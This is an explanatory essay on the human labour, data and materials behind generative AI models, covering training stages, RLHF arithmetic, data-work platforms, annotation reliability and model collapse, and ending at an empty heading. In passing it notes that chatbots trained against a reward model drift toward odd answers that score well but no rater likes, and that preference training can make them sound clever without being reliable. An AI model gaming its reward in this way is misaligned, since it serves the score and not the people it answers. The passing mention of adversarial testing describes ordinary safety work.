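# The Labour and Materials Behind Generative AI

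## What a generative model is made from

Generative artificial intelligence is software that produces new text, images, sound, video or computer code on request. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are two widely used examples. Each product runs on a model, which consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and some code that uses them to turn a request into an answer. A company sets the weights through training, in which its computers process an enormous quantity of existing material and adjust the weights a little at a time to improve the output.

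Most of the material used to train a generative model comes from people who wrote, drew or programmed for other reasons. The company adds data work, in which people produce, label, check or filter the data used to build and test models. The computers that train the model sit in data centres, which use electricity and often water for cooling, and their chips are made from mined minerals. Authors, trade unions, companies and regulators argue about nearly every part of this supply, including whether writers deserve payment, what an AI company owes to workers employed by another firm, and who should bear the cost of a new power line or mine. Those arguments are hard to follow without a rough idea of how a model works and how a company builds one.

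### Predicting the next word

A language model takes some words and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a university textbook, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for". With the vocabulary cut down to four candidates, the probabilities are 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". To write, the software draws one word at random in proportion to these numbers, as if it were rolling a loaded die. Suppose it draws "all". It adds the word to the text and works out new probabilities for what follows "So long and thanks for all", where "the" now stands at 0.77. Then it draws again. A whole essay comes out this way, one piece at a time. (Strictly, the pieces are tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks.)

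The random draw explains why the same question can bring different answers on different days. Developers can turn the randomness up or down. The model first gives each candidate a raw score, here 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, and a formula converts the scores to probabilities:

probability of a word = e^(score/T) ÷ (sum of e^(score/T) over all candidates)

T is a setting called temperature. At T = 1 the formula gives the figures above. At 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95, so the software almost always writes the same thing. Always choosing the most likely word produces generic, repetitive text, while sampling at T = 1 picks a strange word often enough to spoil a page. Developers usually choose a temperature between these extremes.

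A model that predicts the next words in a text can answer questions, because a question is text with a likely continuation. CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a sentence that breaks off after "The actress that played Rose in the 1997 film Titanic is named", where the most likely next words are the actress's name. Image models also learn from patterns, in their case how pixels relate to one another and to captions, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, a help page for the public.

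### From collected text to daily use

Companies divide the work of building a model differently, but the order of the steps is much the same. They collect text, pretrain the model, fine-tune it, train it on feedback, test it, release it, and keep it running for users.

Many developers begin collecting training data with Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that publishes snapshots of the web, each holding billions of pages. They add books, encyclopedias, academic papers and code. Dolma, an open collection of English training text, contains three trillion tokens. Commercial collections are larger. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the European Union's AI Act, reports more than ten trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. The company also obtained private datasets from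 other firms and used its own earlier models to generate synthetic training data.

This stage depends above all on the people who write the text, including journalists, novelists, programmers, scientists and people answering strangers' questions on forums. Website owners can post a file called robots.txt to ask companies to keep their crawlers (programs that copy pages) away. Engineers then build filters to remove duplicates, spam, adult material and personal details. The work also requires storage, network links and a good deal of computing. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million and attributed $4 million of that to data processing, as much as the final pretraining run and all later training combined.

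In pretraining, the computers go through the collected text and, at each position, compare the model's prediction with the word that comes next. The penalty for each guess is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right word. If the sentence continues with "all", at 0.44, the penalty is about 0.8; if it continues with "that", at 0.08, the penalty is about 2.5. A procedure then shifts every weight slightly in whichever direction would have made the penalty smaller, and this repeats across the whole collection. Nobody has to mark the answers, because the text already contains them. Pretraining therefore needs relatively few people, mainly researchers to design the run and technicians to keep the machines going. It also needs large numbers of specialised chips running together for weeks or months, with the power and cooling to match. Some developers split this stage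 further. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes pretraining, then "midtraining", then an extension that lets the model handle longer documents.

A pretrained model continues text fluently but is a poor assistant. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Fine-tuning corrects this by training the model further on requests paired with good responses. People wrote the early examples. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, reports that roughly 13,000 were used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Later developers often use millions of examples, some written by people and some generated by machines. OpenAI says that it and its vendors worked with "experienced professionals" to create data resembling office work for GPT-6 Astra.

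Synthetic examples reduce the need for human writers, but generating them takes a lot of computing. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that Olmo 3's developers used about 4.9 million GPU hours on Frontier, a supercomputer in Tennessee, to generate training data. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip that does most of the computing in AI. A single GPU would have to run for about 560 years to reach 4.9 million hours.

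The next stage is training on feedback. Some qualities of an answer, such as tact, are easy to recognise but hard to write down as a rule. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes the usual remedy, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which paid annotators rank alternative answers and their rankings guide further training. To annotate is to attach a label, a score or a correction to a piece of data. A company can also use AI feedback, where a model judges the answers instead of a person, and a program can often check answers in mathematics or code. This stage also takes a lot of chip time, because the model has to generate a great many answers to be judged.

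Testing draws on much of the same labour and materials. Staff run standard examinations, whose questions people had to write, and hire others to provoke the model into bad behaviour. In its September 2026 report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it engages crowd workers through "data work platforms" for choosing between answers, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Specialists also take part. One exercise paired five biologists who had doctorates with experts in language models for 16 hours, to see whether the teams could match world-leading specialists. Other tests need no human subjects but use the same chips as training.

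To release a model, a company copies its weights to the data centres that will serve customers and decides which safeguards and instructions to add. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable, the public version, has extra safeguards that block requests in dangerous areas of biology or computer security. Mythos relaxes some of them for vetted users. Staff also write a system prompt, a set of instructions that the software silently places before the user's text. Claude Opus 4's system prompt was 1,700 words.

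Running a generative model takes electricity and chips for every answer, and people to monitor the service. These people include content moderators, who judge whether material is allowed and whose judgements can become training data for automatic filters. Users can also supply training data for later models. OpenAI says it may train on people's conversations with ChatGPT, subject to their privacy settings, and Anthropic (2026) lists users' interactions with the model as training data in its EU summary for Claude Opus 5.

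### One request, followed backwards

One sample prompt in Jurafsky and Martin is a request to translate "Chop the garlic finely" into Hindi. When a user types it into a chat window, the service puts the system prompt in front of it and sends the whole text over the internet to a data centre, a large building full of servers with heavy-duty power and cooling. There a group of GPUs holds the model's weights in memory and calculates the first token of Hindi, then repeats the calculation for each later token until the sentence is complete.

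The company that designs a GPU usually has another company manufacture it. AMD designed Frontier's chips, for example, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produced them. A chip factory builds up circuits in layers on thin discs of very pure silicon. It needs steady electricity, clean water, chemicals, and machine tools that only a few firms can supply. Other plants make the memory, join it to the processor and assemble the servers. Mines and refineries supply the quartz for the silicon and the metals for the wiring.

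The model also depends on people's work. It can translate the sentence because its training text contained recipes, Hindi prose and passages that human translators had put into both languages. It responds with a translation rather than another cooking instruction because it was fine-tuned on examples of how to respond to requests. A rater may have preferred a plain translation over one with a lecture attached. Someone may have labelled abusive messages to train a filter to distinguish them from harmless ones like this.

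Labour is harder to trace than materials. Training spreads each contribution over billions of weights, so nobody can trace the Hindi word for garlic in the answer to the person who taught it to the model. The technical record can link kinds of work to kinds of model, but connecting a particular worker with a particular product takes further evidence, such as a contract, a payslip, a task screen or an admission by the company.

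### The firms in between

The company that trains a model often buys the work of raters and labellers through an intermediary instead of hiring them directly. There are three main kinds.

An outsourcer is a firm that employs data workers, usually on its own premises, to serve a client company. The industry calls this business process outsourcing, or BPO, and such firms may also run call centres. A labour platform is a website that gives tasks to people it treats as independent contractors. *Humans in the AI loop*, an explainer from the British campaign group Privacy International, cites Amazon Mechanical Turk, where clients post many kinds of small jobs, and Remotasks, a labelling platform owned by the data company Scale AI. Expert marketplaces such as Mercor are labour platforms that recruit lawyers, doctors, programmers and other professionals for data work.

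### Where the evidence comes from

The most direct sources on how models are built are companies' own technical reports, the system cards that accompany releases, and, in Europe, the summaries of training content. These describe methods well but give much less detail about who did the work. Court files can go further, since a lawsuit may force a company to disclose documents it would have kept private, but they cover only the issues in the case. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued over the copying of their books, and Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion.

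Some evidence about workers comes from surveys, such as those of Fairwork, a research project that rates digital platforms on how they treat workers. Surveys measure pay and hours, but it is hard to draw a proper sample from a workforce that no one has counted. Ethnographers, who spend long periods among the people they study, see how a task or an office works, though usually in only one or two places. Much of what the public knows came first from journalists. A 2023 investigation by *The Verge*, for instance, drew on the accounts of annotators in Kenya. Journalists reach people under confidentiality agreements, but they tend to find those with complaints.

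All these sources have to make up for how little companies publish about their suppliers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 points of disclosure, and the average was about 41. Companies earned 31% of the available points on how they acquire data and 26% on computing. One point is for disclosing how a company's data labourers are paid, where they are located and what protections they have. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani et al., 2025) had already listed data labour among the subjects on which most developers stayed opaque from one edition to the next, although several companies stated that year that they used no human labour to create training data.

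The index measures what a company discloses, so a score does not prove good or bad conduct. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies disclose little because copyright lawsuits make it risky to describe training data, and because they may regard their computing as a competitive secret. But IBM earned every point on data, computing and the other inputs, while Mistral and Midjourney earned none, which the researchers take as a sign that disclosure depends a good deal on the company's choice. Sometimes the developer does not have the figures. A company that rents its chips from a cloud provider may have to ask the provider how much energy a training run used. Since 2025 the index has given credit to developers that say they lack the figures and name the supplier.

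## Data work: the tasks people do for generative models

Data work means producing, labelling, checking and filtering data for AI models, and it includes very different jobs. A student drawing boxes around cars in photographs does data work, and so does a lawyer writing a marking scheme for contract questions. In both cases, someone has set the task to get data for a model.

*A typology of artificial intelligence data work* (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar definition and adds that companies often outsource the work to low-paid and marginalised people. That is true of much data work, but a highly paid radiologist and a low-paid student may label the same scan, so pay is better left out of the definition and measured separately.

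Muldoon and colleagues do not count the engineers who design and train models as data workers. But an engineer who writes sample solutions for a model to learn from is doing data work, unlike one who writes the program that trains it. In early 2024, the data company Scale AI asked Mercor to find it 1,200 software engineers, as Josh Dzieza and Hayden Field reported for *The Verge* in *Feeding the machine*.

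Content moderation overlaps with data work because a moderator's decision to remove a post may later be used to train an automatic filter. Melbourne Law School's *An AI job boom?* includes moderation among data workers' tasks, whereas Muldoon and colleagues exclude social media moderators whose decisions never reach an AI system. Their test is more exact, although a moderator may have no way to know whether a decision reaches one.

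Ordinary use of a chatbot is not data work, even when the company trains on the conversation, because the user only wants an answer. Dzieza's "You Could Be Next", published in *The Verge* in March 2026, describes a writer, whom Dzieza calls Katya, who took a job through Mercor scoring conversations between a chatbot and real users. 科技迷M (2026), in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*, gives a long extract in Chinese. Many of the users seemed to be in Malaysia and Vietnam, practising their English. Katya was doing data work when she scored the chatbot's tone and how well it followed instructions. A user who presses a thumbs-down button comes closer to doing data work, since the press is a label, but nobody set the user that task or can reject the result.

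A harder case arose in April 2026, when Meta told its American staff that it would record their mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and screenshots to give its models real examples of people using computers. According to Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026), the chief technology officer told an employee that staff could not opt out on a work laptop. Accounts conflict on whether Meta trained any model on the recordings. These employees have less choice than chatbot users, but they are still doing their ordinary jobs, so they supply data without doing data work unless a manager asks them to repeat a task for the recording.

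### One preference, worked through

The task most closely associated with chatbots is choosing the better of two answers. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* compares this kind of judging to editing, since the worker has to decide whether a text is clear, accurate and well structured.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to explain to a seven-year-old why the moon changes shape, and a rater has to choose between two answers. Answer A says, a little flatly, that the sun always lights half of the moon and that we see more or less of the lit half as the moon travels around us. Answer B tells a charming story in which the earth's shadow creeps across the moon. The rater chooses A because B is wrong. The earth's shadow causes eclipses, not the monthly phases.

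The company uses choices like this to train a reward model, a second model that reads a request and an answer and gives a single number, higher for answers that raters are likelier to prefer. Say it currently scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4. A standard formula turns the two scores into a prediction:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(rA − rB))

Here rA and rB are the scores. The gap is 0.8, e^−0.8 is about 0.45, and 1 ÷ 1.45 is about 0.69. Equal scores would give 0.5, and a gap of 3 would give 0.95. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to both scores does not change the result.

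The penalty is a negative logarithm, as in pretraining. It is calculated from the probability the model assigned to the rater's choice. The rater chose A, so the penalty is −ln(0.69), or about 0.37. If the rater had chosen B, it would have been −ln(0.31), or about 1.17.

Training then raises the score of the chosen answer and lowers the other by the same amount. That amount is the step size times the probability the reward model had given to the rejected answer, so less expected choices change the scores more. Here B had a probability of 0.31 and the step size is one half, so A rises from 1.2 to 1.355 and B falls from 0.4 to 0.245. The predicted probability that a rater prefers A becomes 0.75. If the rater had chosen B, each score would have changed by half of 0.69. A would have fallen to 0.855 and B would have risen to 0.745, and the predicted probability that a rater prefers A would have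 been 0.53.

The procedure changes scores by adjusting the reward model's weights, which also changes the scores of many other answers. A choice between answers about the moon can therefore slightly alter the score of an answer about tides. This arithmetic is simplified and leaves out that effect, as if the company could set each score directly.

Raters often disagree. If a hundred of them saw this pair and 69 chose A, the pushes would cancel out at a gap of 0.8, because 69 pushes of 0.31 one way equal 31 pushes of 0.69 the other way. Divided opinion therefore produces a small gap between scores. The gap is the same whether the 31 were careless or thought a child would enjoy the story more.

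Once the reward model predicts raters' choices reasonably well, the company uses it to train the chatbot. The chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them without anyone reading them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score when the chatbot drifts too far from its earlier behaviour, because otherwise it tends to produce odd answers that score well but no rater would like.

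### InstructGPT and its forty contractors

OpenAI's researchers had already used human preferences to train models that summarise text. In the acknowledgements of *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), they thanked their contractors by name and called the data they provided "essential". Two years later the company applied the method to general requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the human work involved in unusual detail.

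The researchers hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and through Scale AI. In a screening test, they compared candidates' judgements of sensitive text and rankings of answers with their own, looking for roughly 75% agreement, and marked candidates' written answers to delicate requests out of seven. The contractors who passed worked on two of the three datasets.

| Dataset | Requests used in training | Who wrote the requests | What the contractors did |
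|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | about 13,000 | mostly contractors | wrote a good answer |
| Rankings | about 33,000 | mostly customers | ranked four to nine answers |
| Reinforcement learning | about 31,000 | customers only | nothing; the reward model scored the answers |

The contractors wrote fewer separate pieces than the total of 13,000 suggests, because the researchers made several demonstrations from one instruction by changing the examples that came with it. The contractors' answers were also short, averaging 38 tokens, or a sentence or two. Ranking four answers compares six pairs and ranking nine compares 36, so the 33,000 ranking requests produced at least about 200,000 pairs like the one about the moon.

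Contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group from the same suppliers, who had not been screened, agreed 77.3% of the time. Both figures are well above the 50% expected by chance and close to the 73% agreement among OpenAI's own researchers when they compared summaries. Two raters still disagreed on about one comparison in four.

Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given some worked examples. InstructGPT also made up facts about half as often (21% against 41%) on tasks where the source text contained all the information needed, but it did no better on two tests of social bias.

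Raters who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had, which answers most of the concern that the judges were favouring a model shaped by their own tastes. The test requests came from customers whose requests the team had kept out of training, and raters also preferred InstructGPT on requests that customers had written for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge, however, that they fitted the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to human values in general.

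### From ranking answers to writing the test

Training on preferences made chatbots pleasant and fluent. By about 2025, according to Dzieza, people in the industry worried that it also made them good at sounding clever without being reliable. Programming was the exception, because a computer can check whether code runs, which lets a model practise by trial and error. No comparable check exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write down what good work in their field looks like.

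Briefly's *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers* excerpts a passage describing the routine on Katya's first project for Mercor. Hundreds of people in a shared chat channel wrote requests that a user might make, then the ideal answer to each, then a detailed checklist of what made that answer ideal. One task took several hours, and other workers reviewed the results.

The ideal answers developed from InstructGPT's demonstrations. The checklist, known in the industry as a rubric, is newer. Suppose a lawyer asks for a letter telling a tenant how to end a lease. Her rubric might give five points for stating the correct last day for notice, three for saying that notice must be in writing, and two for plain language, and subtract four for citing a nonexistent law. A letter with the right date, plain language and an invented law earns 5 + 2 − 4 = 3 points out of 10. A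 stiffly written letter that gives the right date and says that notice must be in writing earns 8. Software converts these scores into rewards of 0.3 and 0.8.

A preference rater judges only the answers on the screen, whereas a rubric can be used to mark any number of later answers to the same request, usually by another model. The lawyer's judgement, mistakes and omissions therefore affect more answers. If she forgets to reward a polite tone, the training does nothing to preserve the model's politeness. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* compares the job to designing a bar exam, and the comparison fits because the same rubric can be used to teach a model or test it. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler, in an account excerpted by Longreads (2026), describes typing rubrics into an online table and queueing on a round-the-clock video call to discuss a task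 with a reviewer.

Some workers write requests meant to make the model fail. A pharmacist might ask how many tablets to dispense for a ten-day course at two a day, and mention in passing that the patient already has the first three days' supply. The correct answer is 14. If the model's answer is 20, the pharmacist writes up the correct answer and the reason for it. A question that the model always gets right is of little use in training that rewards correct answers, because every attempt earns the same reward. In adversarial testing, workers similarly write requests meant to draw unsafe responses from the model.

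Training agents takes more elaborate material. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps by operating software. A company would not want it to learn on real customers' accounts, so programmers build a copy of an office system and fill it with invented people and documents. In one task, the agent might have to reimburse an employee who paid £180 a night for three nights in a hotel, where the firm's limit is £150, and who submitted the same £60 train receipt twice. The correct payment is three nights at £150 plus £60 for the train, or £510. A program then checks the accounts and gives the reward only if they show one payment of that amount and no damage to other records. An accountant has to think up the task, plant the duplicate receipt and decide what counts as damage. Much of the building is software engineering, but it produces material for training and testing, so it is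 also data work.

Demand for this sort of evaluation has attracted investment. Mercor raised $750 million in November 2026, at a valuation of $20 billion, to sell the evaluation of agents to businesses (Riley 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*). Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matches 29 public sets of test tasks to the US government's list of occupations. They cover 208 of 923 occupations and 924 of 18,797 listed tasks, which leaves many tests to be written. Coverage is uneven, with 29 of 36 occupations covered in computing and mathematics but 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. Mercor sells the work that would fill these gaps, so it has an interest in finding them.

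Robots need examples of movement, and text is a poor source of them. A worker may wear a camera while folding towels, or steer a robot arm by remote control while the system records every motion. Someone else may then mark when the hand closes on the cloth and caption each step. Workers do similar tasks with video that involves no robots. Futurism quotes Katie Williams, a video editor who had spent six months captioning and rating clips for Mercor. In a passage quoted by Longreads, Dzieza also met a chemist who had found work demonstrating poker and singing for AI.

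### Two ways of sorting the work

Researchers have sorted data work by what it does for an AI system and by how companies organise it. Both schemes are older than most of the tasks people do for generative models.

In *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator*, Tubaro, Casilli and Coville (2020) grouped the work by its function. They studied small online jobs in France in 2017 and 2018, using 908 questionnaires, interviews, and the platforms' marketing. Some workers prepared AI by making or labelling data. They read sentences aloud to train voice assistants, or drew a circle round each tomato in a picture of a salad. Others checked the output of systems already in use. One transcriber compared short recordings with a virtual assistant's interpretation of them. Others imitated AI, doing by hand what customers thought a machine was doing. An intern told the researchers about a start-up that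 advertised automated luxury travel recommendations and sent all the work to people in Madagascar. Imitation could also be an honest stage of development. The founders of Julie Desk, a scheduling assistant, answered every request themselves for eight months to learn what they needed to automate.

Ideal answers and robot videos are clearly preparation. Katya's scoring of real conversations is verification, but it is also preparation if the company trains its next model on her scores. Ranking answers from an unreleased model falls between the two, since the rater checks output as a verifier does, but before there is a product on the market. Tubaro and colleagues expected such overlaps and described a continuum. The overlaps have grown because developers now keep training on the output of earlier models.

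Their idea of imitation needs the most care. A contractor writing an ideal answer is in a sense playing the part of the chatbot, but no customer receives the answer, so nobody is misled. With a robot, the distinction between preparing AI and imitating it can depend on where the robot is. A person who steers it in a laboratory to record examples is preparing AI. If the same person takes over by remote control in a customer's kitchen because the robot cannot manage the dishes, that is imitation, though the recording may still become training data.

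Muldoon and colleagues sorted the organisations that arrange data work into six types, according to whether the workers are self-employed or employees, whether the organisation belongs to the AI company, and whether an outside supplier specialises in AI data. They drew on 46 interviews at Sama, an outsourcer, in Kenya and Uganda in 2023, and on earlier research on platforms.

| | Self-employed workers | Employees |
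|---|---|---|
| Outside firm, many services | general platform, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk | general outsourcer |
| Outside firm, AI data only | AI data platform, such as Appen | AI data outsourcer, such as Sama |
| Inside the AI company | internal platform, such as Microsoft's UHRS | in-house staff |

Mercor's contracts fit the AI data platform type. But Muldoon and colleagues say that workers on such platforms return tasks one by one, without coordination, and they found close supervision and several stages of checking at outsourcers. Katya's project had managers, a shared channel with hundreds of colleagues, software monitoring her computer, and a line of reviewers after her. Fowler could not finish a task without waiting to see a reviewer. An expert marketplace of this kind combines a platform's contracts with much of an outsourcer's supervision. Scale AI's request to Mercor is also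 hard to classify, because one data company was finding workers for another and the table covers only one firm at a time. Muldoon and colleagues offered their six types as simplified models of a messy industry, and the types remain useful for noticing when a firm combines features of two.

### Labelling as interpretation

Sama's clients expected at least 95% accuracy, and up to 99% for self-driving cars. Such a target makes sense when a supervisor can check whether the box drawn around a car in a street scene fits. OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, but nobody could count their disagreements as mistakes because there were no correct answers to check them against.

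Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, argue that labelling is a form of measurement and should get the same checks that social scientists apply to their own instruments. They reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had run or done annotation. They say a team has to define what it wants to measure, turn the definition into instructions, apply them, and then check whether the results are reliable (repeating the measurement would give the same result) and valid (they capture what the team set out to measure).

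The InstructGPT researchers had to turn a general idea of harm into questions that contractors could answer. They first asked whether an answer was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much guessing about how people would use the text. They instead asked narrower questions, such as whether the answer denigrated a protected group or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. These questions were easier to answer but measured something slightly different. The researchers made other such decisions in the instructions, for example telling contractors not to assume that "football" meant American football.

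Contractors labelling the training data had to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, but for the final evaluation the researchers told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The evaluation rule favours the plain, correct answer about the moon over the charming, false one. A conscientious rater following the training rule might have chosen the false answer, reasoning that a seven-year-old would understand the story.

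Two raters can therefore disagree about the moon answers for different reasons, and Harvey and colleagues distinguish five. One rater may have skimmed the story and missed the mistake, which is an error. The instructions may not specify whether accuracy matters more than charm, which is ambiguity. The request may lack the information needed to decide, such as whether the parent wants a bedtime story or help with homework, which they call impossibility. The raters may have different tastes, which is subjectivity. Or one of them may have asked a chatbot to choose, which they call a problem of identity. Even if the chatbot chooses sensibly, its choice isn't the human preference the task is meant to collect.

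Retraining a careless rater helps with errors, but ambiguous instructions need to be made clearer and impossible requests need to be changed. Harvey and colleagues cite research in which managers blamed workers for low agreement, rejected their answers and withheld their pay. If the instructions were unclear, the next group of workers would disagree too.

High agreement can also be misleading, because coders may agree more when their labels record less detail. One of the interviewees had coded trial transcripts for gender stereotyping, including references to a woman's sexual behaviour. Lawyers and witnesses interrupted each other constantly, and coders could not settle whether a reference that recurred in one exchange counted once or three times. The team decided to code longer stretches of text, which it expected to improve agreement, but the labels then no longer recorded how often a reference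 was repeated. The interviewee thought that hearing a claim five times would affect people more than hearing it once.

A team can look for some of these problems by giving the same rater the same item again weeks later. If raters contradict each other but each stays consistent, the cause is more likely a difference of view than carelessness. Harvey and colleagues cite a survey of more than 80,000 papers on language technology, of which only 56 reported such a check. Their own study is based on interviews with ten researchers, all in North America, so it offers little direct evidence about commercial labelling, where a worker may see an item once, for an unnamed client, and never learn what the label was for. Tubaro and colleagues interviewed a 25-year-old French worker who had circled tomatoes. The worker assumed that everyone knew what a tomato was and that the circles must be useful to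 someone, but could not say why.

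## What it means for a model to depend on human labour

People who say that AI depends on human labour may mean any of three things, which a baker's work can illustrate. She makes sourdough from a starter, a live culture of yeast and bacteria, that a neighbour gave her twenty years ago. Her bread has origin dependence on that gift, because it could not have come to exist as it is without it, but she never needs another. It has continuing dependence on flour, which she needs new every week. Its marginal dependence on an ingredient is how much worse it would be with somewhat less of that ingredient. Its marginal dependence on salt is small, because few customers would notice a tenth less, even though bread with no salt at all is hard to sell.

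A chatbot's origin dependence is on the text and human judgements used to train it. Once trained, it can keep answering without more of either, so continuing dependence applies to the next version or to an update that covers recent events. Marginal dependence can be small even where origin dependence is total, because each extra piece of data tends to help less than the one before. If every doubling of a set of human rankings adds 5 points to a model's score on some test, cutting the set from 100,000 rankings to 90,000 removes about 0.15 of a doubling and lowers the score by less than one point.

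### The claim that AI is really human labour

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued in *There Is No A.I.* (2023) that large models are made of people and are better understood as a new way of combining many people's work than as a new kind of mind. Critics of the industry often make the blunter claim that generative AI is really human labour.

The argument starts from the premise that a model's abilities come from what people have written, drawn, ranked and corrected. This requires only origin dependence, meaning that the model could not have come to exist without human labour. That is true of today's chatbots because of their training text alone. But it doesn't show that generative AI is really human labour, since chatbots could not have come to exist without electricity either, and that doesn't make generative AI electricity.

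Critics often add that AI companies depend on a continuing supply of human work. That premise could be true one year and false a few years later.

To conclude that a model is "really" human labour, the argument must also assume that the rest of the process only stores or rearranges what people put in. No degree of dependence on human labour can establish that. One defence comes from Karl Marx, who treated machinery as stored past labour that passes its value on to the product and adds none. On that view, chips and data centres are labour too, since people made them. But the claim then applies equally to tractors, so it no longer identifies anything special about AI.

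The claim is not literally true of chatbots, because people are not doing the work while the customer waits, as they were at the start-up that sent its "automated" travel recommendations to workers in Madagascar.

The relevant sense of dependence varies with what someone wants to achieve. A novelist who wants payment for books already used in training needs to show only origin dependence. A strike by annotators would put pressure on an AI company only if there is continuing dependence on their work, and enough marginal dependence that losing it would harm the company.

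### Learning without human examples

Some programs have learned without human examples. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016, first trained on about 30 million positions from strong players' games. A year later, Silver and colleagues described its successor, AlphaGo Zero, in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and learned only from games against itself. At each turn it searched ahead for promising moves, and training then adjusted the program to prefer the moves the search had favoured and to predict the winner more accurately. After three days and 4.9 million of these games, it won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee.

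The system no longer learned from human game records, but it still depended on the rules and on the researchers who designed the learning procedure. A computer can apply the rules to a finished game to determine who won, so no annotator has to judge the play. This is a good counterexample to the idea that machine learning always repackages human skill. It does not carry over directly to chatbots, because no rule determines whether a letter of condolence is good.

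In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) set out to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. They wrote 16 short principles. A model answered provocative requests, criticised each answer against one of the principles and rewrote it, and the researchers trained the model on the rewritten answers. Next, the model produced pairs of answers, and a model chose the one that fitted a principle better. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model, as RLHF does with human raters' choices.

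People no longer labelled the harmful answers, but they supplied about 135,000 comparisons for helpfulness, which the researchers combined with about 183,000 machine comparisons for harmlessness. People also wrote some 42,000 of the provocative requests, and the model acting as judge had learned from human text what harm looks like. This kind of AI feedback greatly reduces the human labour behind each judgement and leaves more of the judging to the few people who write the principles. Anthropic still hires crowd workers to choose between answers, according to its report of September 2026.

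DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used neither examples nor raters for one stage of training. In 2025 it reported training a pretrained model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on problems with checkable answers. The model wrote many attempts at each problem, and a program rewarded those whose final answer matched the known one or whose code passed a set of tests. The model's score on a demanding American school mathematics competition rose from about 16% to more than 70%.

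People had still written the pretraining text, the problems, the reference answers and the tests. The model's reasoning was hard to read and mixed several languages, so for DeepSeek-R1, the version meant for general use, DeepSeek added a small set of readable examples that human annotators had helped clean up.

Training on checkable problems also creates a continuing need for new ones, because a task is of little use if the model always fails it or always gets it right. Barber and Denain, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people who build or buy such material. Several wanted a success rate of at least 2% or 3% to begin with, and one suggested dropping a task once the rate reached about 70%. As a model improves, it therefore needs harder problems, which someone has to provide.

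### Training on a model's own text

A company can also use one model to write training text for the next. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write text to replace them, fine-tuned another model on that text, and repeated the process. Later generations became worse at predicting real text. Given the start of a passage about medieval church architecture, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

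When each model is trained on the previous model's output, rare things disappear first. Suppose a word makes up one in every thousand words of real text, and a model writes a sample of 1,000 words. The chance that the word never appears is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If it doesn't, the next model has no example of it, and in this simple case the word cannot return in later samples.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that a sensible developer would not throw the original text away. When they kept the human data and added each synthetic batch to it, performance stayed stable. They could prove why for a simple statistical model. Call the first model's error 1. If each generation replaces the data, each adds another 1, and the error after ten generations is 10. If the batches accumulate, the tenth is only a tenth of the data, so its random error counts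 for a tenth, and the squared error grows by only 1/100. The total after ten generations is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/100 ≈ 1.55

and it never passes π²/6, or about 1.64, however long the process goes on.

That result is about whether models deteriorate. *Strong Model Collapse*, by Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), reports a less reassuring result on whether more data keeps improving them. Even one synthetic example in a thousand can cap the benefit of a larger training set. Researchers have used "model collapse" for both problems and several others.

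Together, the studies give developers a strong reason to keep the human text they already have, but a weaker reason to think they need an endless supply of more, except to cover new events and subjects that nobody has written about. Synthetic data has already replaced much of the writing that contractors did for fine-tuning.

### Proofs that nobody had found

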